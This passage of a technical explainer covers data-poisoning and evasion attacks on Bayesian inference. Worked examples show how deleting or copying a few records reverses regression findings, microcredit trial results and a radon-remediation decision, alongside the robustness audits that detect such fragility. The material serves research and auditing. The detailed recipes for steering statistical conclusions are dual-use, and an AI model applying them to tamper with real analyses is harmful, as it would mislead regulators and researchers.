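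Carreau and colleagues prove that the relaxed weights approach the optimum, with the expected squared distance shrinking in proportion to one over the number of steps. The proof assumes independent draws, which MCMC doesn't produce. It also assumes that the objective curves upwards in every direction, which isn't true in their own simulated regression. Each record's log-likelihood in that regression is a combination of the same six functions of the parameters, so the covariance matrix for 100 records has rank six at most, and the objective is flat in all other directions. The objective is still convex, but many sets of fractional weights do equally well.

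Rounding causes more trouble. The procedure keeps the whole part of each weight's distance from 1, then rounds up fractional parts above one half, largest first, until the budget runs out. This finds the nearest permitted set of weights, which doesn't necessarily give the lowest divergence. In the twenty-measurement example with a budget of ten, identical measurements have identical gradients and so keep identical weights. The descent ends with a weight of 0.5 on every high measurement and 1.5 on every low one. These weights reach the target exactly, but every fractional part is one half, so the rule returns all the weights to 1, leaving the data unchanged. Exact ties like this are rare in real data.

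### Searching in whole steps

The second family, integer-steps coordinate descent, never leaves the whole numbers. At each step the attacker estimates the gradient $g_i$ and the variance $H_{ii}$ of every record's log-likelihood, then makes the single deletion or copy with the lowest value of

$$-|g_i| + \tfrac12 H_{ii}$$

This approximates the resulting change in the divergence. The search stops when no permitted change has a negative value, or after a maximum number of steps. A simpler version leaves out $H_{ii}$.

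Carreau and colleagues adapted the one-step baseline from the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient once, on the clean data, and picks the $B$ records where it is largest in absolute value. The attacker then deletes each of these records or adds one copy of it, depending on the gradient's sign.

With exact gradients and a budget of ten, the attacks on the twenty measurements end as follows.

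| Attack | Changes made | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Divergence from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| One-step baseline | 10 deletions | −0.50 | 0.32 | 1.3 |
| Relax and round | None left after rounding | 0.50 | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| Coordinate search | 6 deletions, 2 copies | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Best possible | 5 deletions, 5 copies | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0 |

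The baseline overshoots because it computes the gradient only once. As the posterior nears the target, the gradients shrink and then change sign, but the baseline has already allocated its whole budget. With a budget of seven, it would have deleted seven high measurements and ended at a mean of −0.04 and a divergence of only 0.05. The coordinate search stops two changes short of its budget because no single change would help further, although a different combination of changes would have been perfect.

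### The regression experiments

The simulated study used 100 records, one predictor, a true slope of 0.3 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The attacker's target was the clean posterior with the mean of the slope changed to zero. The clean posterior's standard deviation for the slope was 0.048, so the attacker had to move the mean by about six standard deviations.

Ten changes shifted the posterior noticeably. With 20, the poisoned posterior overlapped substantially with the target, and with 30 the two means almost coincided. The attacks mostly deleted or copied records with high leverage. From 30 changes on, every method except the baseline reached a divergence of around 0.1, and the methods that used curvature did best. The baseline's divergence rose beyond 30 changes as the slope went past zero. Unlike the coordinate search with curvature, the relax-and-round methods also got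 worse beyond 40 changes, because larger budgets left more weights at fractional values and rounding did more harm.

Noisier data were easier to attack. With almost no noise, ten changes had little effect, because deleting a point that lies on the line doesn't move the line. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, ten changes lowered the mean slope to about 0.05.

Carreau and colleagues also tried to change the learner's uncertainty about the slope without moving the posterior mean. Deleting 25 records far from the centre doubled the standard deviation, and deleting 40 nearly tripled it. Making the learner overconfident was harder. With 35 or more changes, the standard deviation fell by only about a quarter, and the mean drifted away from its clean value.

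The second study used real Boston house-price data, with 404 houses and 13 predictors. The learner used a horseshoe prior, which pulls small coefficients strongly towards zero but barely changes large ones, and had to rely on MCMC. The attacker wanted the number of rooms to seem irrelevant to the price. Carreau and colleagues took the posterior means from the clean data, set the coefficient for rooms to zero and generated an artificial dataset from those values. They used the posterior from that dataset as the attacker's target.

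With 30 changes (about 7% of the houses), the coordinate search cut the mean coefficient for rooms from 3.2 to 0.8. It deleted expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few, and copied an outlier that had many rooms but a middling price. The posteriors for the age coefficient and most of the others hardly moved. With 50 changes (12% of the houses), the posterior for the rooms coefficient was concentrated near zero. The baseline again went too far with more than 40 changes.

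The attack therefore controlled a single coefficient well without disturbing the neighbouring ones, but it matched the whole target posterior less closely. With 30 changes, the divergence fell from 96 to 22. Two normal distributions of equal width with a divergence of 22 would have means 6.6 standard deviations apart. The divergence is a rough figure because Carreau and colleagues computed it from variational approximations to the two posteriors.

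### Making "your" look innocent

The supplement to the paper describes an attack on a Bayesian spam filter for text messages. The learner fitted a logistic regression to 979 messages, half of them spam, using the presence or absence of 48 common words. It classified 86% of the test messages correctly. The attacker wanted the learner to associate a spam word with legitimate messages, and tried this separately for "your" and "send". The target was a normal approximation to the clean posterior, with the sign of the mean of that word's coefficient reversed.

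On the clean data, the probability that the coefficient for "your" was negative was 0.006. The one-step baseline raised it above 0.9 with 25 changes, equal to 2.6% of the training messages. For "send", where the probability started at 0.19, ten changes were enough. Neither of the more sophisticated methods reached 0.9 for either word at any budget tested, though both came closer to the target as a whole. They shifted these coefficients less because a bigger shift in one would have disturbed the other 47.

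So an attacker who cared only about the word would have done better with the crude method. The experiment measured the learner's beliefs about words, but Carreau and colleagues don't report how much more spam got through. A changed coefficient could mislead an analyst who reads the model, but its effect on the filter may be small because the filter also uses the other words.

### Changing the values instead

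Deleting and copying data points cannot introduce new values. Naveiro and colleagues describe an extension that keeps the target posterior and the KL divergence but lets the attacker alter the recorded values. *Posterior Attraction with Exponential-Family Likelihoods and Their Conjugate Priors* (Caballero, Naveiro and Lunday, *Bayesian Analysis*, 2026) presents this extension for exponential-family likelihoods, such as the normal and Poisson, with conjugate priors.

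This setting is convenient because the data affect the posterior only through a few totals. *Patterns of Scalable Bayesian Inference* (2016) gives the general rule. If $\eta$ holds the parameters of the prior in their natural form, the posterior has parameters

$$\eta' = \eta + \sum_i \big(t(x_i),\, 1\big)$$

The function $t$ extracts a record's sufficient statistics, which are all the likelihood uses from that record. The final 1 counts the records. Changing a value alters only one term of the sum, so the attacker can calculate the new posterior by addition instead of running a Markov chain.

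For normal data with unknown mean and variance, the statistics are each measurement and its square, which add up to 10 and 25 over the twenty measurements. To produce the posterior that the learner would have reached from twenty measurements with mean 0 and the same variance, the attacker needs a sum of 0 and a sum of squares of 20. Changing four of the 1.5s to −1 achieves both and keeps the count at twenty. Deleting five high measurements and copying five low ones would also bring the sum to 0, but the squares would add up to only 15, so the learner would underestimate the noise.

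Conjugate models are not very robust to extreme values. In *Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families*, Diaconis and Ylvisaker (1979) characterised conjugate priors as those for which the posterior expectation of the data's mean is linear in the observation. Doubling the change to an observation therefore doubles the shift in this expectation, and an attacker is limited only by the range of values that would pass as genuine.

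*Indiscriminate Disruption of Conditional Inference on Multivariate Gaussians* (2024) describes an earlier attack on normal models that also alters observed values. The attacker tries to push the victim's posterior for some unobserved variables as far from the correct one as possible, without aiming for a particular result, while keeping the altered values fairly probable to avoid suspicion. The observed values affect the posterior's mean but not its covariance, so the victim stays exactly as confident as before.

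### The price of a full target

Carreau and colleagues study only what they call an oblivious learner, who has not considered that anyone might tamper with the data. The attacker knows the records, the likelihood and the prior, although attacks built with the wrong prior worked nearly as well on the housing data. The experiments show how vulnerable an undefended analysis is, but they don't include a learner who checks the data.

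The attacker must also specify the entire target distribution, including parameters of no interest. Naveiro and colleagues object to this requirement, and they measured its effect in a simulated regression with 200 records and two strongly correlated predictors. The attacker wanted to move the mean of the first coefficient from about 2 to 0. They replaced the KL divergence with the maximum mean discrepancy, which can compare either whole distributions or only chosen averages.

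With 100 changes, an attack on that mean alone moved it to 0, but also moved the other coefficient from about −0.8 to 0.7. An attack aimed at a full target posterior kept the other coefficient near −0.6 but lowered the first only to about 0.5. When two predictors are strongly correlated, it is easier to lower one coefficient while raising the other than to change one alone. With a correlation of 0.2, the two attacks did equally well. Targeting a single mean therefore takes fewer changes mainly when the attacker can accept the side effects. It also loses the convexity of the KL objective.

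Some of the budgets are large. Naveiro and colleagues describe theirs, which went up to half the sample, as deliberately large, and an attacker who can alter 20% or 30% of a dataset has extensive access to it. A rough calculation for a simple mean shows why the simulated attack needed such a large budget. In a sample of $n$, deleting a measurement that lies $k$ noise standard deviations from the mean moves the posterior mean by about $k/\sqrt{n}$ posterior standard deviations. To move it by $z$ posterior standard deviations, the attacker must delete about $z\sqrt{n}/k$ records. With $z = 6$, $k = 2$ and $n = 100$, that is 30 records, or 30% of the data. With $n = 10{,}000$, it is 300 records, or 3%.

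Attack budgets therefore look small when the sample is large or the evidence in the clean data is weak. The coefficient for "your" started 2.4 posterior standard deviations from zero, compared with about six for the simulated slope. In a microcredit study of 16,560 businesses, 20 changes turned an inconclusive estimate into a positive one.

### Removing duplicates

A learner who suspects copying could delete repeated records before fitting the model. Carreau and colleagues say this would throw away valid data, because real datasets often contain genuine duplicates. They add that the attacker can set $L = 1$ to use only deletions, which are much harder to detect.

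How much valid data the defence would discard depends on the records. Two houses rarely share all 13 measurements and the price, but short text messages reduced to 48 yes-or-no answers are often identical. The reply about deletions is stronger, because in one of the attacks on "your" the attacker deleted eight spam messages containing the word and copied only three messages of any kind. Removing duplicates would have undone little of that attack.

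An attacker who cannot copy records has fewer targets to choose from. In the twenty-measurement example, deleting seven high measurements brings the mean to −0.04, but it leaves the learner only 13 measurements, so the posterior standard deviation rises from 0.22 to 0.28. No set of deletions can move that mean and keep the original precision. An attacker who can also edit values could get around this limit by disguising copies with a little noise, as in the attacks on data filters. A defender with an independent count of the records, such as the enrolment list of a clinical trial, could notice that some are missing.

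## Can a few deleted records reverse a Bayesian conclusion or decision?

Some of the attacks on whole posteriors changed 20% or 30% of the data. Many attackers would be satisfied with a smaller effect, such as changing the sign of an estimate or reversing a decision. Statisticians studied this narrower problem long before it became a security question, because records also go missing by accident.

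### From one record to the worst few

Carreau and colleagues trace the idea to Cook, who in 1977 deleted records from a linear regression to detect outliers, and to Johnson and Geisser, who in 1983 measured how particular records affect a posterior predictive distribution. Most later Bayesian work also aimed to detect outliers. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a record generally counts as an outlier in this work if deleting it changes the posterior a lot, as measured by KL divergence. An analyst can't tell from this measure whether a conclusion would change. The divergence may be large only because the noise estimate changed, and records that have little effect individually may reverse a finding when deleted together.

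Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, looked for the smallest share of the data whose removal would overturn a finding, for example by changing an estimate's sign, changing whether it is statistically significant, or making it significant in the opposite direction. Checking every subset is impractical. Even if each analysis takes one second, trying every set of four records out of 400 takes more than 33 years.

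Their shortcut gives each record a weight, as the poisoning attacks do, and computes the derivative $\psi_i$ of the estimate $\hat\phi$ with respect to each weight. Deleting a set of records $S$ should then change the estimate to about

$$\hat\phi - \sum_{i \in S} \psi_i$$

To find the most damaging set of a given size, the analyst only has to sort the derivatives and pick the records with the most extreme ones. The analyst then deletes those records and refits the model. If the conclusion changes, it is fragile, however rough the approximation was. If it doesn't, another set of the same size might still overturn it.

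Broderick and colleagues applied this to a study of Oregon's lottery for places in Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The study reported health benefits for about 22,000 people, mostly with p-values well below 0.01. Deleting around 0.5% of the people reversed the sign of most of these effects, and one effect lost its significance after ten deletions. The final estimate for poor households in a Mexican cash-transfer programme was harder to reverse, requiring 697 deletions, or 6.6% of the sample. But three deletions removed the significance of the effect on their better-off neighbours, even though the original analysts had already discarded that group's extreme values.

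A precise estimate can be fragile because, in a larger sample, an attacker can delete a smaller share of the records and still shift the estimate by the same number of standard errors, as with the attacks on a simple mean. If measurements follow a normal distribution, deleting the highest 1% lowers their mean by about 2.7 standard errors in a sample of 10,000 and by about 27 in a sample of a million. A conclusion is harder to reverse when the effect is large compared with the noise in individual records.

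### The same check for a posterior

Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to posterior sampling by taking the derivatives from the covariance identity. In a Bayesian analysis, an effect can be called significant if its 95% credible interval, the central 95% of the posterior, excludes zero. They approximated the ends of this interval as the posterior mean plus or minus 1.96 posterior standard deviations, and worked out how each record affects both ends.

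The linear prediction is very accurate in simple models. For a normal mean with known noise and a flat prior, it underestimates the size of the true change by exactly the fraction of records deleted, so deleting 1% of the records makes the prediction 1% too small.

Sampling noise causes more trouble. When the noise variance is unknown, a record's influence on the mean grows in proportion to its distance from the average, but the error in estimating that influence grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the most influential records are the hardest to assess. Nguyen and colleagues use the bootstrap to put an interval around each prediction, and give no verdict if the interval includes the point at which the conclusion would change.

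The method was less reliable for hierarchical models. One test used 87,390 observations of drought and tree deaths across Europe. The posterior mean of the main coefficient was −1.88, almost four standard deviations below zero, which linked drought to more deaths. The method predicted that deleting 0.17% of the observations would reverse the sign, but refitting showed that it took 0.22%, or about 190 observations. It also predicted that deleting 0.17% would move the entire credible interval above zero, but this took 1%. An attacker who trusted these predictions would have deleted too few records, although deleting 1% was still enough to reverse the conclusion.

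### The microcredit trial

All three groups of researchers analysed a trial in Mexico that covered about 16,560 household businesses and randomly gave some of them better access to small loans. The model compares the average profits of businesses that had this access with those of businesses that didn't. Broderick and colleagues fitted it by least squares, while Carreau and colleagues used a Bayesian version with very weak priors.

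| Analysis | Records changed | Estimated effect on profit | Standard error or posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broderick and colleagues | None | −4.55 | 5.88 |
| | 1 deleted | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| | 14 deleted | −10.96 | 5.57 |
| | 15 deleted | 7.03 | 2.55 |
| Carreau and colleagues | None | −4.71 | 6.02 |
| | 1 deleted, modest target | −3.67 | 5.62 |
| | 20 deleted or copied | 6.28 | 3.22 |

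Deleting a single business flips the sign of the estimated effect of microcredit on profits and cuts the squared standard error by about 70%. With 14 or 15 deletions, an analyst could report either that microcredit significantly reduces profits or that it significantly raises them.

Nguyen and colleagues fitted almost the same Bayesian model as Carreau and colleagues. They found that deleting at most 0.1% of the records (16 businesses) makes the posterior mean positive, and that deleting at most 0.36% (59 businesses) puts the credible interval entirely below zero. They couldn't determine with their method whether deleting up to 1% could put the interval entirely above zero. The other two analyses suggest that it could, so the inconclusive result probably reflects noisy influence estimates rather than a robust conclusion.

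The attack by Carreau and colleagues changed more records than the 15 deletions and moved the effect slightly less. Its goal was harder to achieve because it also involved matching the rest of a target posterior. They built the target by adding a fixed amount to the profit of every business with access to the loans. When the amount was 100 and the attacker could delete only one record, the attack did not delete the most influential business. Deleting it would have moved the effect in the right direction, but it would also have changed the noise estimate so much that the posterior as a whole ended up further from the target. When the amount was 10,000, the attack deleted that business. The 20-change attack also used 10,000, and it changed the noise estimate considerably as well as the effect.

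The trial is easy to attack. Its estimate on the clean data was only 0.8 posterior standard deviations below zero, so the data did not establish the sign. After the 20 changes, the credible interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43, barely excluding zero. A normal model also fits profits poorly, because a few businesses make or lose far more than the rest.

A better model doesn't remove the problem. Broderick and colleagues also tested a Bayesian hierarchical model designed for such extreme profits, which they fitted to seven microcredit trials by variational inference. The average effect among profitable businesses was 0.078, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.033. Deleting nine of about 35,000 households was enough for the credible interval to include zero, and deleting 74 made the estimate negative. The approximation predicted that deleting 163 would put the interval entirely below zero, but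 it didn't. The approximation was also wrong for one measure of how much the effect varies between countries. It predicted that deleting 0.5% of the data would lower this measure from −2.3 to −4.1 on a logarithmic scale, but the measure rose to −0.2 after refitting.

### Audits that an attacker could use

Statisticians designed these checks to expose fragile findings, but the checks also identify the records an attacker would want to delete. *Stress-Testing Causal Claims via Cardinality Repairs* (Gabbay and Guan, 2025) addresses a problem even closer to the attacker's. The user names a target range for a causal estimate, and the system finds a small set of records or a subpopulation whose removal moves the estimate into that range. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) presents a method that handles millions of observations. The paper acknowledges that someone could use the method to steer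 an estimate, but argues for openness on the grounds that the sensitivity exists whether or not anyone measures it.

An outsider may also be able to add records but not delete them, for instance when several hospitals or data brokers contribute to one dataset. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) proposes checking for this threat before any attack happens. The auditor lists the records each source could plausibly add and sets a limit for each source. If the limits apply to nested groups, such as contributors within sites within networks, the auditor can find the worst possible additions exactly by taking candidate records in order of their effect and skipping any that would break a limit.

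Naveiro and colleagues point out that their one-step attack ranks records in the same order as the audit by Nguyen and colleagues when the attacker can only delete records and wants to move one posterior average. The stronger attacks from Naveiro and colleagues rerank the records as the posterior changes, and can target several averages or a decision.

### Reducing the target to a few averages

To let the attacker ignore most of the posterior, Naveiro and colleagues replace KL divergence with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ by looking for the function whose average differs most between them:

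$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \sup_f \big( E_P[f(\theta)] - E_Q[f(\theta)] \big)$$

The search covers a family of functions of limited size, and the choice of a kernel $k(\theta, \theta')$ determines the family. The attacker doesn't have to carry out the search, because the square of the discrepancy depends only on averages of the kernel:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P, Q) = E_{P,P}[k(\theta, \theta')] - 2E_{P,Q}[k(\theta, \theta')] + E_{Q,Q}[k(\theta, \theta')]$$

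The subscripts show which distributions the two independent draws $\theta$ and $\theta'$ come from. With a Gaussian kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical, so the attacker still needs a complete target distribution.

Now suppose the attacker cares only about the average of one quantity $h(\theta)$, such as a regression coefficient, and chooses the kernel $k(\theta, \theta') = h(\theta)h(\theta')$. The draws are independent, so the average of each product is a product of averages, and the expression becomes

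$$E_P[h]^2 - 2E_P[h]\,E_Q[h] + E_Q[h]^2 = \big(E_P[h] - E_Q[h]\big)^2$$

The attacker now needs only a target value for one average. With several quantities, the kernel is a sum of such products, and the objective is a sum of squared differences.

Write $\Delta$ for the current average of $h$ minus its target. By the covariance identity, the derivative of the objective with respect to record $i$'s weight is

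$$2\Delta\,\mathrm{Cov}_w(h, s_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the record's log-likelihood. In the example with ten measurements of 1.5 and ten of −0.5, the posterior mean is 0.50. If the attacker wants a mean of 0, the derivative is about 0.05 for each high measurement and −0.05 for each low one. Deleting seven high measurements nearly reaches the target, and this objective ignores the wider posterior that results.

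The attacker gives up convexity in exchange. Suppose the ten low measurements keep a weight of 1 while the ten high ones share a weight $t$. Ignoring the weak prior, the posterior mean is $1.5 - 2/(t+1)$, and the objective is its square. The objective is 0.25 at $t = 1$, 0.69 at $t = 2$ and 1.00 at $t = 3$. If it were convex, its value at $t = 2$ could not exceed 0.625, the average of its values at $t = 1$ and $t = 3$.

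This example still has only one minimum, but in general an attack on a few averages can get stuck at a poor solution. Naveiro and colleagues guarantee only that the relaxed search comes near a stationary point, where no small permitted change to the weights would help. This guarantee again assumes independent draws. If the attacker uses the same number of draws at every step, some error remains however long the search runs.

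### Side effects on other coefficients

In the simulated regression with two correlated predictors, the attack that lowered the first coefficient's mean by about 2 also raised the second coefficient's mean by about 1.5, reversing its sign. The clean posterior predicts a side effect of this size because the two coefficients had similar spreads and a correlation of −0.77.

An analyst who knows that the second predictor has a negative effect might notice the reversal. The attacker could add the second coefficient's mean to the averages held fixed, but the attack would then have to work against this correlation.

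The attacker also has to choose the averages carefully. In their attack on the first coefficient's posterior variance, Naveiro and colleagues aimed to raise it from 0.014 to 0.5. This goal can be written as targets for the averages of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_1^2$, but the average of $\beta_1^2$ also rises when the mean moves away from zero. Shifting the mean by 0.11, about one posterior standard deviation, removes 94% of the objective without widening the posterior. The attack shifted the mean in this way and then stalled, with the variance no higher than before. Replacing $\beta_1^2$ with the squared distance from the clean mean removed this shortcut, and the variance rose to as much as 0.28.

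### Twenty soil samples

The second study used real data and a posterior that the attacker could only sample. The Meuse survey measured heavy metals in the soil at 152 sites beside the river. Naveiro and colleagues modelled the logarithm of the zinc concentration using distance from the river, elevation, organic matter and whether a site flooded often. They used a Gaussian process to account for neighbouring sites being similar. In the clean data, frequent flooding was associated with more zinc, and its coefficient had a mean of 0.42 and a 95% credible interval from 0.18 to 0.66. A regulator might use this result to restrict building on land that floods, so a developer would have a reason to hide it.

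The attacker could only delete sites and aimed for a mean of zero. In one of the most effective runs, deleting 20 sites (13% of the data) lowered the mean to 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. The coefficients for distance and elevation also changed slightly. The relax-and-round attacks came close to the target with 20 deletions, while coordinate search needed 30 and the one-step attack did not come close even with 40.

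For comparison, Naveiro and colleagues deleted the 20 sites whose zinc levels most strongly supported a flooding effect, given the rest of the model. The posterior median fell only to 0.27, and the credible interval still excluded zero. Only eight of those 20 sites were among the ones the optimised attack had chosen. The effect of deleting a site depends on which other sites remain, because nearby sites and the other predictors can account for the same zinc.

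### Changing a decision

An attacker who wants a particular decision may not need to change any conclusion this much. A Bayesian decision-maker assigns a utility $u(d, \theta)$ to each action $d$ and chooses the action with the highest average utility over the posterior. Suppose the attacker wants the action $d_A$. For every rival action $d$, define the gap

$$g_d(\theta) = u(d, \theta) - u(d_A, \theta)$$

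The victim will choose $d_A$ if the posterior average of every gap is negative (with only two actions, there is just one gap). Because these are posterior averages, the attacker can use the same kernel with the gaps as the quantities of interest. The attacker sets the target for each average to $-\gamma$, a small margin below zero. Once the squared discrepancy is below $\gamma^2$, every average gap is within $\gamma$ of $-\gamma$ and must be negative.

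The method also works for decisions on a continuous scale, such as a dose, if the utility is strictly concave in the dose. The attacker then makes the average slope of the utility zero at the desired dose $d_A$. For example, if the utility is $-(d - \theta)^2$, the slope at $d_A$ is $2(\theta - d_A)$, so the attacker has to move the posterior mean of $\theta$ to $d_A$.

Naveiro and colleagues tested a two-action version on a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 homes across 85 Minnesota counties. A regulator has to decide whether to order work to reduce radon in the basement of a new home in Lake County. The work costs 2,000. Doing nothing has a health cost of 700 for each picocurie per litre of radon, capped at 50,000. The regulator should therefore order the work if the expected radon level is above about 2.9 picocuries per litre.

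On the clean data, the expected health cost was 2,188, so the regulator would order the work. The attacker, perhaps a developer who wants to avoid the expense, could delete homes from the survey, except those in Lake County. Deleting seven homes in five other counties, 0.76% of the data, lowered the expected health cost to 1,976 and reversed the decision. With six deletions, the average gap was 0.0, so seven was the smallest number that worked.

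### How the effect crossed county lines

The hierarchical model estimates each county's radon level from its own homes and from a trend, shared by all counties, that relates radon to uranium in the soil. Deletions in other counties can therefore affect the estimate for Lake County, which would be impossible if the model treated each county separately.

As a made-up example, suppose that log radon levels in different counties vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that homes vary around their county's level with a standard deviation of 0.8. In a county with eight surveyed homes, the weight on the county's own average is

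$$\frac{8 \times 0.2^2}{8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.8^2} = \frac{0.32}{0.96} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The trend gets the other two thirds. An attacker who can't alter the records of the eight homes can still change the estimate by deleting records of homes elsewhere that help determine the trend. When the data are clean, sharing information this way makes estimates for small counties more accurate.

The homes also share one noise estimate, which affects the regulator's expected cost because costs depend on the radon level rather than its logarithm. If the logarithm is normal with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma_y^2$, the average radon level is $e^{m + \sigma_y^2/2}$, so a lower noise estimate reduces the expected cost even if $m$ stays the same.

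Naveiro and colleagues separated the two effects by evaluating the cost at the posterior means of the parameters, which gives slightly different totals. The county's log radon level fell by only about 0.08, which reduced the expected cost by about 173. The smaller noise variance reduced it by another 46.

The attack lowered expected costs in four of the five counties where it deleted homes, but raised them in Carver County, where the two deleted homes had low radon levels. Deleting low readings seems to work against the attacker, but it may have helped lower the cost in Lake County, because unusually low readings also increase the estimated noise.

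Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the decision there was already close, with the expected health cost exceeding the cost of the work by only 9%. The result shows that an attacker can reverse a marginal decision without touching the most relevant records, but it doesn't show how many other counties' decisions would be as easy to reverse. A developer with many planned homes could likewise attack only the decisions that were nearly tied.

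## How are inputs altered to change a Bayesian prediction or its stated uncertainty?

A developer who can't delete homes from a radon survey could still misreport the features of a new home. The regulator would then apply a sound posterior to the wrong input. Arce and colleagues designed two evasion attacks on Bayesian predictions. In a point attack, the attacker moves one expected quantity, such as a predicted mean, to a chosen value. In a distribution attack, the attacker tries to make the whole predicted distribution, including its spread, match a chosen one. Both attacks use samples from the posterior, so they work whether the victim used MCMC or variational inference.

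### Moving one expected quantity

Let $g$ be the quantity the attacker cares about and $\mu(x')$ its average under the posterior predictive distribution at the altered input $x'$. If $g$ is the outcome itself, $\mu$ is the predicted mean. If $g$ is a utility, $\mu$ is the expected utility. The attacker wants $\mu$ to equal a target $G$ and can move the input by at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_{x'}\; \big(\mu(x') - G\big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$$

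The gradient of this objective is a product of two unknown averages:

$$2\,\big(\mu(x') - G\big)\,\nabla\mu(x')$$

The attacker can estimate each of the two factors from posterior draws. Using the same draws for both gives a biased result, because the errors in the two estimates are correlated.

For example, take a regression $y = \theta x$ plus noise, where the posterior for $\theta$ has mean 2 and variance 1. An attacker who wants a predicted mean of 2 should move the input to $x = 1$. If the gradient estimate uses the same single draw of $\theta$ in both factors, it averages $2(5x - 4)$, because the average of $\theta^2$ is 5. The search then settles at $x = 0.8$, where the predicted mean is only 1.6. Larger samples shrink this error, and separate samples for the two factors remove it.

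For the second factor, Arce and colleagues use

$$\nabla\mu(x') = E\big[\nabla g(x', y) + g(x', y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x', \theta)\big]$$

The first term applies when the quantity depends directly on the input, as a profit does when it includes production costs. The second accounts for the change in how probable each outcome is. If the outcome is a known function of the input, the parameters and some independent noise, the attacker can differentiate that function instead and get a much less noisy estimate. The attacker then uses the estimate in projected gradient descent.

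### The mean of a linear regression

Bayesian linear regression needs no sampling, because the predicted mean is $m^\top x$, where $m$ is the posterior mean of the coefficients. The shortest change that reaches the target is

$$x' = x + \frac{G - m^\top x}{\|m\|^2}\,m$$

This has the same form as the smallest change that moves an input across a linear classifier's boundary, and it doesn't depend on the spread of the posterior. The posterior mean $m$ is the least-squares estimate under a very weak prior and the ridge regression estimate under a suitable normal prior, so the Bayesian mean prediction is exactly as easy to move as the corresponding classical prediction.

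Suppose $m = (-1, 2)$ and the input is (0.5, 0), so the predicted mean is −0.5. To raise it to 3, the attacker moves the input to (−0.2, 1.4), a distance of 1.57. An attacker limited to a distance of 0.5 does best to move that far in the same direction, which raises the mean to 0.62.

Arce and colleagues simulated a regression with the same coefficients, initial mean and target. They report that a change of about 0.3 reached the target, but with coefficients of this size it could raise the mean by only 0.67, so the experiment must have differed from its description. The sampling method closely matched the exact solution at every attack size, so the experiment still supports that method, but it is poor evidence that small changes are enough.

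The tests on real data used linear regression to predict wine quality, the heating needs of buildings and Californian house values. The attacker tried to move each predicted mean to twice the average outcome in the training data.

| Data | Distance to target, no attack | Change of 0.2 | Change of 0.5 | Prediction error, no attack | Prediction error, change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 4.75 |
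| Heating | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 | 0.80 | 2.90 |
| Housing | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 2.37 |

The housing model was the easiest to attack, with a change of 0.2 cutting the distance to the target by 84%. The wine target was a score of about 12, although scores in the data run only from 3 to 8. A user who checked whether predicted scores were possible would notice a successful attack, but an attacker aiming for a believable score would need a smaller change.

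### Reshaping the whole predictive distribution

In a distribution attack, the attacker chooses a target distribution of outcomes $\pi_A(y)$ and minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_A(y) \,\|\, \pi(y \mid x', D)\big)$$

Only the second distribution depends on the altered input. The attacker is therefore looking for an input at which outcomes drawn from the target have the highest average log probability. That probability is itself an average over the posterior, and differentiating its logarithm gives a ratio:

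$$-E_{y \sim \pi_A}\left[\frac{E_\theta[\nabla\pi(y \mid x', \theta)]}{E_\theta[\pi(y \mid x', \theta)]}\right]$$

In the poisoning attacks on a whole posterior, the gradient of the KL divergence was a difference between two averages, which is easy to estimate. A ratio of two averages is harder to estimate, because replacing its numerator and denominator with sample averages gives a biased result even though each sample average is unbiased.

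Suppose the posterior contains two equally probable parameter vectors. Under one, the outcome has probability 0.9 and doesn't respond to the input. Under the other, it has probability 0.1, which rises at a rate of 0.1 as the input changes. The true ratio of the average rate to the average probability is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. An estimate of this ratio from one posterior draw is either 0 or 1, so it averages 0.5. The average falls to 0.30 with two draws, 0.17 with four and 0.12 with eight. Averaging a million two-draw estimates would give a precise value near 0.30, not the true 0.1.

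*Unbiased MLMC stochastic gradient-based optimization of Bayesian experimental designs* (Goda, Hironaka and colleagues, 2020) shows that this kind of bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of draws, though it can still make a search fail. In the paper's test problem, the best design was at 1.05, but a search using one inner draw per estimate would have moved toward infinity.

Plugging in better approximations does not solve the problem in general. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) proves that whenever the inner estimates are sometimes wrong, some function of them has a biased average. The proof uses the squared error of the inner estimate, which should be zero but is positive whenever the estimate is wrong, so its average is too high.

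### Removing the bias with random levels

Arce and colleagues borrowed a method from Goda and colleagues called multilevel Monte Carlo. Write $r_\ell$ for the estimate of the ratio from $2^\ell$ draws. As the number of draws grows, the average estimate approaches the true ratio, which is therefore the one-draw average plus a series of corrections:

$$E[r_0] + E[r_1 - r_0] + E[r_2 - r_1] + \cdots$$

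In the example, the sum starts 0.50 − 0.20 − 0.13 − 0.05 and converges to 0.10. The attacker can't compute infinitely many corrections, but can pick one term at random, estimate it, and divide the estimate by the probability of picking that term. On average, each term then counts exactly once, so the result is unbiased.

The probabilities must fall by more than half per level to keep the average computation finite, because each level takes twice as much computation as the one before. If they fall too fast, the attacker occasionally divides by a tiny number and gets a very inaccurate estimate. The attacker can avoid both problems only if the corrections themselves shrink quickly.

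To do this, Goda and colleagues split the draws at each level into two halves and compute the correction as the full-sample estimate minus the average of the two half-sample estimates. With two draws in the example, the correction is 0 if both draws are the same parameter vector and −0.4 if they differ, so it averages −0.2, as required. Most of the sampling error cancels in the subtraction. In their test, the mean square of the corrections fell about threefold per level, and an estimate needed only 2.21 draws on average.

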